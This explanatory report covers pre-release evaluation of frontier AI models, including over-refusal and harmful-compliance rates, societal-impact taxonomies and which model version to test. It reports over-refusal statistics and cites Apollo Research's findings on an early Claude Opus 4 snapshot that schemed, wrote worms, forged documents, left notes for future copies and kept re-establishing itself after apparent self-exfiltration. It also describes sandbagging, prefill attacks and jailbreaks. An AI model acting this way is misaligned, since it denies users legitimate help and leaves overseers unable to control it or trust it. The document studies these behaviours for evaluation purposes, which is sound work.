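# Evaluating a frontier AI model's effects on society before release

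## What a pre-release evaluation is and why harmless answers are not enough

In a pre-release evaluation, a developer or an outside body tests and judges an AI model before the developer offers it to users. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the evaluation has to establish whether the developer may release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Much of the testing deals with how a chatbot answers harmful requests. But a model that millions of people use also has effects beyond its conversations. It can make software easier to attack or to defend, alter how campaigns reach voters, and shift which work employers pay for. Changes like these, when they affect people or institutions at scale, are the model's societal effects, and they can reach people who never use it.

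### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather and clean large amounts of text, images or audio. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections inside the network, whenever it makes mistakes. A language model's task is mostly to predict the next word. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving.

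Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward the outputs that human raters prefer and penalise the others. Models learn to refuse requests such as one for bomb instructions mainly at this stage. Roughly, pretraining gives a model its abilities and post-training shapes its behaviour, though a growing share of recent gains in ability has come from post-training.

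The developer then builds the model into a system, with an interface, web access and filters. For example, ChatGPT is a system that contains the model GPT-5.

Pre-release evaluation overlaps with training, though it nominally comes afterward. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Along the way they save copies of the model, called snapshots, and a test result strictly applies only to the snapshot tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly reports on the final snapshots, though the company also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to measure what the model can do.

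Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harmful use of a released model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed, to people and organisations it has vetted. A developer can also make the model itself worse at a dangerous task, which is called capability trimming. The safeguards a model needs depend on thresholds, which are levels of capability that the developer sets in advance and that trigger stronger protection or a halt. A model passes CB-1, one of Anthropic's thresholds, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes a higher threshold, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, "with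 some uncertainty", that the new model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

Readers outside the company learn such things from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, traces system cards to the "model cards" of 2019, which were short sheets on a single trained model and its intended use. A system card also covers the product around the model and the reasons for releasing it. Because the developer writes the card, it chooses the tests, thresholds and wording. Samadi complains that the weaker cards give conclusions but show too little of how the developer reached them, so it is sensible to look for the test that supports each safety claim.

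### How testers score harmless dialogue

Dialogue harmlessness is how reliably a model declines harmful requests in conversation while still answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would never help a criminal, but it would not help anyone else either. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse to explain "how to kill a Python process", an example from the test suite *aiXamine* (2025), even though the user only wants to stop a running program. Testers therefore need both harmful and harmless prompts, and they get separate error rates for answering the harmful ones and refusing the harmless ones.

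Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define them formally. They sort every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and then compute:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | harmful prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". A model can stay safe on a harmful prompt without refusing outright, by helping with the innocent part of it, which is why *OR-Bench* (2024), a public collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous plus 600 toxic ones, calls refusal "a false binary". Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on OR-Bench and three other test sets. Five of the OR-Bench results show how differently models can fail:

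| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of giving unsafe answers to harmful ones were essentially uncorrelated (−0.032). Airavata refused four in ten harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both, so a model can be cautious and still useful. A refusal rate alone therefore provides very little information. Other language models graded the answers, and the two graders agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on what counted as harmful compliance, so the harm rates are less reliable than the over-refusal rates.

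Anthropic uses the same two measures, with prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. When testers reached Fable 5.1 directly through the programming interface for software developers, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. On claude.ai, the consumer product, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The model's weights were the same, but the system prompt differed. Changing this set of standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message, removed about nine in ten failures. Many of the failures were debatable. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. A drugs charity might call that good advice, but it counted as a failure under Anthropic's deliberately strict grading.

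Models score so near the maximum on the harmless half of this test that it barely distinguishes them. The five Claude models that Anthropic compared refused between 0% and 0.59% of harmless prompts through the programming interface. Longer conversations are harder for models to handle safely. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt handled 99.90% of single harmful requests safely, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of simulated conversations in which the "user" pushed step by step. On claude.ai, the figure for these conversations was 100%.

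### What the score leaves out

Even if a model made no errors of either kind, its developer would know that it behaves well in conversation but would still know little about the effects of releasing it.

Some harms appear only across many conversations, so a test that scores each conversation separately can miss them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single-turn exchanges. Testing longer conversations helps catch gradual manipulation, but it still examines each conversation on its own. Suppose a model improves job application letters, and every letter is honest and better than the draft. No grader would object to any of them. A year later, an employer receives 900 equally polished letters for each post, stops reading them and hires through friends, although no single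 conversation did any harm. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI may narrow people's perspectives or weaken their judgement in a similar way, "without a single clearly harmful event". It is a position paper and presents these as mechanisms to investigate, not as findings. If these effects do occur, a score built from single conversations could not detect them.

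Scale matters for ordinary harms too. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The paper's inputs for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, show the effect of this formula. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of prompts for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the latter. But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of a large sample of real chats, while sexual requests made up 5.93%. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries and roughly 9,000 unrefused sexual ones, a ratio of about 800. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. The formula counts exposure and ignores severity, and the 11 answers about self-harm may well do more harm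 than the 9,000 sexual ones.

A refusal rate also measures a model's willingness to help rather than its ability. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes the usual distinction between capabilities, what a model can do, and propensities, how it tends to behave. Two models that refuse every request for code to break into a hospital's records get the same score, even if one could not write the code and the other could write it in minutes. The difference appears only when someone finds a wording that gets past the refusal, or retrains the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) notes that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but the capabilities acquired in pretraining "remain latent". A refusal rate can also overstate the danger. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered three in ten harmful prompts unsafely, but it is a small model, and its help on a hard task might be useless to an attacker.

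Testing only the answers users receive is enough as long as the model's refusals hold, because an ability nobody can reach harms nobody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. How much this matters depends on what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, so evaluators have to measure that ability separately.

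An answer that satisfies the user can still harm people outside the conversation. A landlord might paste in twenty tenancy applications and ask the model to rank them. The landlord is pleased with the clear, courteous answer, but nineteen families do not get the flat, perhaps for a bad reason, and none of them will ever see or rate the exchange. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that people feel the harms of AI outside the technical evaluation, and that the context of use determines whether a system is safe. Sometimes the transcript cannot show, even in principle, whether a use is harmful, because the request and the output can be the same either way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of altering a photograph of someone, which may be an art project with that person's consent or harassment without it.

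A test before release can only partly catch effects that build up over months or fall on strangers, because those effects happen after release. A developer can measure an ability in advance, and can estimate how many people will use it and who stands in the way. The result will be less precise than a refusal rate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" even for ordinary capability tests, which do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Even so, a rough estimate of a model's effects on society is more useful here than a precise measure of something else. Developers still need the two error rates, because a single answer can do all the harm, as when a person in crisis asks about an overdose.

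### History: GPT-2 and GPT-4

Concern about the societal effects of AI models predates chatbot testing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued whatever text a user gave it, and listed the abuses it foresaw: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam, phishing and abusive posts. GPT-2 was not a chat assistant, so evaluators could not count refusals. OpenAI held back the largest version and released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, while it and outside partners studied the risks. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found minimal evidence of misuse. That finding is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the danger never having been large, which is roughly what people argued about at the time. A staged release can also fail.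 *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recalls that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI published its system card the following March, after more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. The card compares "GPT-4-early", trained to follow instructions with minimal safety measures, with "GPT-4-launch", the version released to the public. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. The card also covers economic impacts, overreliance and "acceleration", the risk that a launch speeds up a race between developers. In the economic section, OpenAI predicts that workers will be displaced, even in fields that have required years of training, such as legal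 services, but it bases this on earlier research and expectations, not on measurements of GPT-4 itself. To study acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk.

By September 2026, the contents list of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included biological weapons, hacking, automated AI research, mental health, political bias, election integrity, influence campaigns by AI agents and the model's welfare. It had no heading for jobs or the economy.

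## Deciding which effects on society to test for

Anthropic's card covers influence campaigns but not jobs because people at the company chose its contents. Every evaluation starts from a list of effects to test for, and an effect missing from the list goes untested, however good the tests are. In some places the law sets part of the list. Evaluators have to draw up the rest, and two published taxonomies are a good place to start.

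### Two ways to sort the effects

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, sort effects by where an evaluator can measure them. They built the framework in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. An evaluator can measure seven categories in the "base system", meaning the model and components such as its training data, before anyone has decided what to use it for. Five more appear only once people use the model. The two columns are separate lists, so the rows do not pair up:

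| Measurable in the model and its components | Measurable only among people and in society |
|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Trustworthiness and autonomy |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Inequality, marginalisation and violence |
| Unequal performance for different groups | Concentration of authority |
| Privacy and data protection | Labour and creativity |
| Environmental costs | Ecosystem and environment |
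| Financial costs | |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | |

Each category on the left contributes to at least one on the right. For example, a developer can find out in an afternoon whether a model works better in English than in Swahili by running the same test in both languages. But no test of the model will show whether Swahili speakers then start doing their work in English, which is an effect on society.

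The taxonomy is more useful for identifying possible effects than for deciding which matter most. It gives cyberattacks and biological weapons only a few lines under "concentration of authority", next to surveillance and military use, although a frontier developer in 2026 needs whole teams to work on them.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead divides testing into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. The same harm, such as misinformation, can appear at all three. At the capability layer, testers count how often the model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they run experiments to see whether people believe those statements, which depends on factors such as labelling and format. In one set of experiments, people believed false content more readily as video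 than as text. At the systemic layer, researchers look at public trust in shared news sources, which also depends on whether a country has working fact-checkers.

The paper gives developers the main responsibility for the capability layer. Companies that build products on the model are best placed to study how people interact with it, while governments and other outside bodies are best placed to study its systemic impact.

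An evaluator can use the categories from Solaiman and colleagues to fill the list, then ask three questions about each entry, one for each of the three layers.

### What a perfect bias score leaves open

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used capability-layer test, illustrates how large the gap between layers can be. It uses multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer. For example, a passage might mention that an older and a younger man both applied for a programming job, and the question might be which of them was bad with computers. The correct answer is "can't tell", and a model that picks the older man is relying on a stereotype. Other questions supply the missing fact, to catch models that answer "can't tell" every time.

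Anthropic included BBQ in its tests of the new model. But a model could answer every ambiguous question in BBQ correctly and still contribute to unfair hiring decisions, because BBQ contains no task like ranking job applicants. The correct answer to these questions is "can't tell", whereas a recruiter who uploads 200 CVs and wants ten names back needs the model to choose on incomplete information. The model might mark applicants down for career breaks, which would mostly affect mothers, without stating or using a stereotype about women. The recruiter may then follow the ranking or ignore it.

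Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI poses the kind of measurement problem social scientists already know. They say evaluators must define a concept such as fairness before they can judge whether a test measures it, and people from outside machine learning should join the debate over the definition. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, "bias" means guessing by stereotype when the text gives no answer. This definition is defensible but narrow. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* cites a worse test, which counted the association of "Norwegian" with "salmon" as harmful stereotyping. Because a heading such as "bias" reveals very little about a test, a reader of a system card should check what task the model performed.

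### What developers report and what they leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how often anyone measures these effects, using the seven model-level categories of Solaiman and colleagues. It covers 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders.

Annotators gave each report a score from 0 to 3 in every category. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "we check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the work. For environmental and financial costs, technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost also earned a 1. When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

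| Effect | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders give far more attention to sensitive content, such as hate speech and toxic language, than to any other effect, and developers give it slightly more. Hardly any developer reports on the people who label data and screen out disturbing material, and outsiders cannot report on them because only the developer knows who did the work and on what terms.

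Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, but much of the gap comes from categories the developers left out. A developer's report scored 0 for every category it omitted, while an outside study of bias counted only under bias. The published averages imply that developers who covered sensitive content at all scored about 1.8 on it, so outside evaluators do report in more detail, though by less than the overall averages suggest. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a badly designed test with thorough documentation would get a 3.

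Google had the highest average score of any developer, at 1.30, while xAI's three releases scored 0 in all seven categories. Reporting became less detailed over time, especially on the environment, where the average fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. However, the average across all categories rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

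The researchers also interviewed ten people who develop or run evaluations, seven of them at companies and non-profits. One company employee said that evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it to avoid looking bad. An academic said companies focus on toxic language because they fear for their reputations. Others cited practical obstacles, namely too few staff and no good tests for most categories.

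Reuel and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, and all ten worked in North America or Europe, so their accounts of motives don't establish how common those motives are. But the accounts are consistent with the change in environmental reporting. Developers published energy and emissions data in 2022 and then largely stopped, so at least in this category, the difficulty of measuring cannot fully explain the lack of reporting.

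The study left out the five categories in the right-hand column of the taxonomy, so it does not show how well developers cover jobs, elections or public trust. Its scores also exclude work on subjects such as biological weapons.

### Environmental cost and concentration of power

Environmental impact also belongs on the list, although it is unrelated to what the model writes. Solaiman and colleagues suggest reporting energy use, hardware, running time and carbon emissions. They point out that there is no agreed boundary for a model's footprint, which may or may not include mining for the hardware and water for cooling. One interviewee in the coverage study complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center". The location matters because the same amount of electricity causes more emissions on some grids than on others.

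A developer has already used the energy for training by the time it decides whether to release a model. The decision still affects the energy used to answer users, which is roughly the energy per answer multiplied by the expected number of answers. The developer can measure the energy per answer before release and forecast the number of answers from the use of its earlier models. It should also publish the energy used for training, because that figure is useful in deciding whether to train the next model.

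Concentration of power is harder to measure. Solaiman and colleagues include in it military use, surveillance and the spread of one culture's norms through a model that people use everywhere. They suggest counting the systems used for surveillance, but concede that secret deployments can be hard to track. Before release, an evaluator can at least record who will get the strongest version, on what terms, and which languages it handles badly. Safety measures belong in this record too. When Anthropic gives only vetted organisations the version of its model with fewer restrictions, it lowers the risk of misuse but also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. That trade-off may well be worthwhile, but an evaluation limited to misuse would leave out the advantage.

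### Tracing and ranking the effects

A list with dozens of entries is too long to test in equal depth. One practical way to shorten the work is to take each capability and write out the chain from ability to use, from use to scale, and from scale to effect. The evaluator then marks which links a test can reach before release. Here is the chain for a model that can rank job applicants:

| Link | Question | Before release |
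|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does a CV rank lower when the only change is a career break? | Testable with thousands of paired CVs |
| Use | Do recruiters follow the ranking or correct it? | Partly testable in a trial with recruiters |
| Scale | How many applications will the model rank? | Forecast from the use of earlier models |
| Effect | Who misses out on interviews and jobs? | Mostly unknown, apart from small pilots |

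Some invented numbers make the chain concrete. Suppose the paired CVs reveal that a career break lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 3 percentage points, and that recruiters in the trial follow the ranking. The developer expects the model to rank 500,000 applications a year, a fifth of them from people with a career break. Then

lost interviews = 500,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 3,000 a year

The forecast is the least reliable number. If it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the answer could be anywhere between 300 and 30,000. The paired-CV test is much more reliable, and it also gives the developer something to fix.

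The evaluator can now rank this effect against others by four criteria: how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and how much the model adds to what people could already do (its uplift). In the hiring case, the harm to each person is moderate and thousands of people are affected. The developer can correct the model, but the correction will not give applicants the jobs they have already missed.

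The model's effect depends on what it replaces. If human recruiters penalise career breaks by 5 points, the same applicants would lose 5,000 interviews under them, and switching to the model prevents 2,000 of those losses. If most of these employers already use an older model with a penalty of 1 point, the new one causes 2,000 more lost interviews. An evaluator has to find out what employers would do without the new model before calling the effect a harm or a benefit.

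Help with making a biological weapon would rank above the hiring effect even if misuse were very unlikely, because the harm could be enormous and irreversible. It therefore justifies long trials with experts, while the hiring effect might get a test with paired CVs and a small pilot.

Solaiman and colleagues would object to ranking the effects at all. They recommend giving all categories equal importance, since evaluations reveal only a limited amount about each. The interviews also suggest that a company free to rank effects can put the embarrassing ones last. But an effect that could kill thousands of people needs more testing than one that costs users a few cents. A reasonable compromise is to use the ranking to decide how deeply to test each effect, keep every effect on the published list, and give a reason for each one that gets little or no testing. People the model is likely to affect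 should help set the order, because deciding that a lost job interview matters less than a leaked address is a value judgement, and engineers have no special authority over it.

### Can developers foresee effects on society?

A sceptic may argue that developers cannot know how millions of people will use a general-purpose model, and that they have a financial interest in finding nothing wrong. On this view, developers should test only the model's abilities and leave its effects on society to regulators and to researchers who can study them once they occur.

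*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* describes Collingridge's dilemma, in which evaluators can change a technology early on but have little information to go on, and by the time they have the information, they have much less influence. Some effects are hard to trace even afterwards. The paper gives the example of the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before they had evidence.

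But waiting also has drawbacks. Developers published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after its release, according to Reuel and colleagues, when many people had already chosen to use it. The dilemma is less severe for a model that a company hosts and can update than for an open-weight model, whose weights it cannot recall. Outside researchers also depend on facts that only the developer has, as the zero for moderation labour in the coverage study shows.

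Evaluators can test a model's effects on society before release without predicting the future of society. They can list likely uses and test those, starting with the most dangerous. They can also look at the effects of comparable technologies, or release the model to a small group first. In the hiring example, the developer can discover that its model penalises career breaks without having a theory of the labour market.

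The sceptic is right about the last step, and right that developers should not be the only judges of it. Under a sensible division of labour, developers would test the ability and the likely use, and publish their forecasts of scale. A regulator could then compare the forecast of 500,000 applications with the real number a year later, and study who got the interviews.

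## Choosing which version of the model to test

A developer that uses paired CVs to test whether its model marks applicants down for career breaks has to choose which version of the model to test, because the same test can give different results on each. The versions include the base model, the snapshots from post-training and usually a helpful-only version, which has had little or no training to refuse. The last snapshot is sold inside a product, where it works with a system prompt, tools and classifiers, which are separate automatic checks that flag or block certain kinds of requests or answers.

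| Version | Question it suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What did the model pick up from its training data? | It continues text and follows instructions poorly, so many test scores mean little |
| Snapshots from post-training | Which abilities and faults are growing, while there is still time to act? | Later training can remove faults or add new ones |
| Helpful-only version | What could someone do with the model if it never refused? | No ordinary user will get it, so it is a poor guide to everyday behaviour |
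| Final snapshot, without filters | How does the released model itself behave? | Refusals can hide ability |
| Product | What will an ordinary user get, and do the protections hold? | Protections can hide both ability and bad behaviour, and the developer can change them at any time |

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's guide to practice among its member AI companies, warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning. At that stage, developers can still measure perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. If perplexity on virology papers falls sharply during training, the model is getting better at predicting virology text, and the developer has an early reason to plan more careful tests.

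A developer can also test a late snapshot on something close to real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations that people had held with an older model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the new answers automatically. The requests were real, though people may ask a new model for different things.

The career-break test should run on the final snapshot and the product, because recruiters will never use anything else. The choice is harder for a hacking test, because the users who matter most will try to remove the model's protections.

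### Why the released model differs from the one first trained

Much of the difference comes from further safety training. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was badly vulnerable to prefill attacks early in its training. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. After targeted training, Claude Opus 4 was only slightly more vulnerable than its predecessors.

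Testing also reveals faults that nobody was looking for. Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from Anthropic's published research on deceptive AI, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. An early snapshot sometimes treated the fiction as fact and mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from that research. Anthropic trained the model on the prompts from those transcripts, paired with answers in the style of an older, unaffected model, and the behaviour largely disappeared.

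Developers also release several versions of a model because of cost and speed. A model that reasons at length before each answer is slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI offered GPT-5 in cheaper "mini" and "nano" versions as well as a more expensive "Pro" one. Products sold under one name may also differ between countries. If one country bans a type of output, the developer has to train the model not to produce it or block it in the product sold there.

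Some developers weaken a dangerous ability on purpose, as the Chinese company Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Others use the same weights with different protections, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Any of these changes can make an earlier test result wrong, sometimes because the model has become more dangerous than the test showed. Post-training adds ability as well as caution, so a model whose March snapshot failed a hacking test may pass it in May.

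### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for scheming, to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4. A model schemes when it covertly pursues a goal against the wishes of the people in charge of it. In most of its tests, Apollo used the system prompt to tell the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", in a setting where deception or sabotage would help.

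The snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, and it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice, but it had never seen so much strategic deception in a frontier model and advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic did not release that snapshot. Its own staff had noticed that early snapshots obeyed almost any harmful instruction in a system prompt, and it attributed most of the results to this fault. When testers told one snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, it searched a simulated marketplace for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the data and, doubting that the omission was the whole cause,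 made several other changes to the training. Early snapshots had agreed to help sell sham medical products in almost every test, while the released model did so about as rarely as older Claude models.

However, Apollo did not test the final model before launch. Anthropic acknowledged this in the system card and inferred from its own automated audits that the model's behaviour in such scenarios was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". Apollo Research published a direct comparison four weeks after launch in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), which covers seven tasks under two kinds of prompt. When the prompt strongly pushed a goal, with phrases such as "Nothing else matters", the released model schemed about as often as the snapshot overall, less often on four tasks and more often on three. When the prompt gave a goal without any pressure, or no goal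 at all, the released model schemed roughly half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any Claude Sonnet model that Apollo had tested.

Anthropic's inference was about half right. The retraining reduced scheming under the milder prompts, which are closer to ordinary use, but made no clear difference under the forceful prompts that were a major basis for Apollo Research's warning. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what protections the company planned, and it remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It would now recommend investigating the cause and doing more safety training before any deployment, which is close to what Anthropic did. Apollo's advice applied only to the snapshot, and it had not checked the model that was released to the public.

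An evaluation that covers only an early snapshot can thus count faults that the developer later fixes and miss faults and abilities that appear afterwards. To correct for this, evaluators can rerun the failed tests on the release candidate. The Frontier Model Forum describes a less demanding method, in which developers test a nearby snapshot thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay small. The Forum says this method is "not yet reliable".

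Using two snapshots can be reasonable if the developer is open about it. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for a small model released in January 2025, lists a near-final version and the launched one. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, and participants in two persuasion tests used the near-final version. OpenAI judged that the later changes were too small to affect those results, and it ran every other test on the launched version. Work that needs people is slow, so it makes sense to start it early, and disclosing the version used lets readers decide how far to discount the results.

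A month earlier, readers of the system card for OpenAI's o1 had less information about which version had been tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, noticed that o1 often scored worse in the card than the preview version it replaced. He concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that OpenAI had apparently tested a different o1 from the one it released. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

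### Helpful-only versions and elicitation

Suppose a test has 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and a model refuses 60 of them and gets three quarters of the rest right. Then

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when it answers = 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%

If the refused questions were no harder than the others, the model would score about 75% for someone who finds a jailbreak, a wording that gets past the refusals. The 30% score reflects both the model's ability and its willingness to answer, and testing a helpful-only version largely separates the two. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping such a version for testing, because even attackers with few resources can get past safety training with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning.

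Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and training so that a test shows a model's full ability. A weak attempt understates ability because all failures look alike in the results. A model may fail a hacking task because it can't do it, or because the tester gave it no way to run code, cut it off too early or let it try only once. The number of attempts alone can change the result completely. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

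chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of at least one success in twelve attempts. The 72% matters to an attacker who needs to break into one server and can see at once whether the break-in worked. Extra attempts help less when a wrong answer looks as convincing as a right one, as with advice on growing a virus, because the user can't tell which answer to trust.

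Companies differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities in tests. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies on safety, covers seven developers. Two had tested a helpful-only version. Two others had reported tests of dangerous capabilities but mentioned no such version, and the remaining three had reported no tests. One developer reported its hacking results over 12 attempts and used the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions.

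How much effort is enough depends on whom the developer is worried about. The Forum advises testers to match the money and skill that a realistic attacker would bring, which might mean published jailbreaks for an amateur and retraining the weights for a well-funded group that could steal them. Its other advice is more practical:

- Work with the staff who did the post-training, since they know how to get the best out of the model.
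- Consider giving the low-refusal version extra training in the dangerous skill.
- Separate failures that a better prompt or tool would fix from limits that a determined attacker would also run into.
- Treat odd patterns, such as success on one task and failure on a very similar one, as a possible fault in the test.
- Leave a safety margin and set a date for retesting, because people find better techniques within months of a launch.

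This guidance is sensible, but it isn't binding, and the companies it describes are the ones that would have to follow it. It also lets the developer decide what kind of attacker to assume, and a developer that assumes attackers will make little effort will get reassuring results.

A helpful-only version may still withhold information. When Anthropic asked the helpful-only version of Opus 4 for detailed instructions on synthesising influenza, about 2% of the transcripts of its reasoning included a plan to hold back detail for safety reasons. However, most of the dangerous-capability tasks that Anthropic checked were so dry and technical that even the ordinary version did not refuse them, so the choice of version matters most when a question sounds dangerous. Either version may also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

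Anthropic found that different snapshots of Opus 4 were strongest in different fields. It tested several ordinary and several helpful-only snapshots, with and without extended reasoning where possible, and included all their scores in the report for the people who decided on the safeguards. This may overstate the danger of the released model, but for a decision about safeguards, that is better than understating it.

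A developer that tests only the finished product learns whether the safeguards stopped its testers, but not what an attacker would gain by getting past them. In tests of malicious coding requests, Opus 4 scored 88% for safety without safeguards and close to 100% with all of them in place. Readers who saw only the second figure would not know how much of it depended on safeguards outside the model, which would no longer apply if someone stole the weights.

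Late testing also leaves little time for repairs. Once Opus 4 believed that it had copied itself off Anthropic's servers, it generally kept setting itself up elsewhere. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this. Anthropic added a targeted fix only very late, and the released model still largely behaved this way. Anthropic was not alarmed, because it trusted its security to prevent such copying and had found that the model rarely tried to copy itself unprompted. A company with weaker security could not have relied on that argument.

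### GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option for hard tasks. The system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected to this in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) ("SOTA" means state of the art). They had found the problem by accident one model generation earlier, when they spent $6,000 running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro did much better, but they could not check the result against OpenAI's figures because GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either.

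OpenAI had published capability scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model scored 58.7% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 53.1% for Anthropic's best model at the time. The critics judged from such scores that Pro was probably the best publicly available system for biological research and for running cyberattacks, but they could find no safety results for it. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because of protections such as OpenAI's classifiers, but complained that outsiders could no longer tell how dangerous the strongest systems were.

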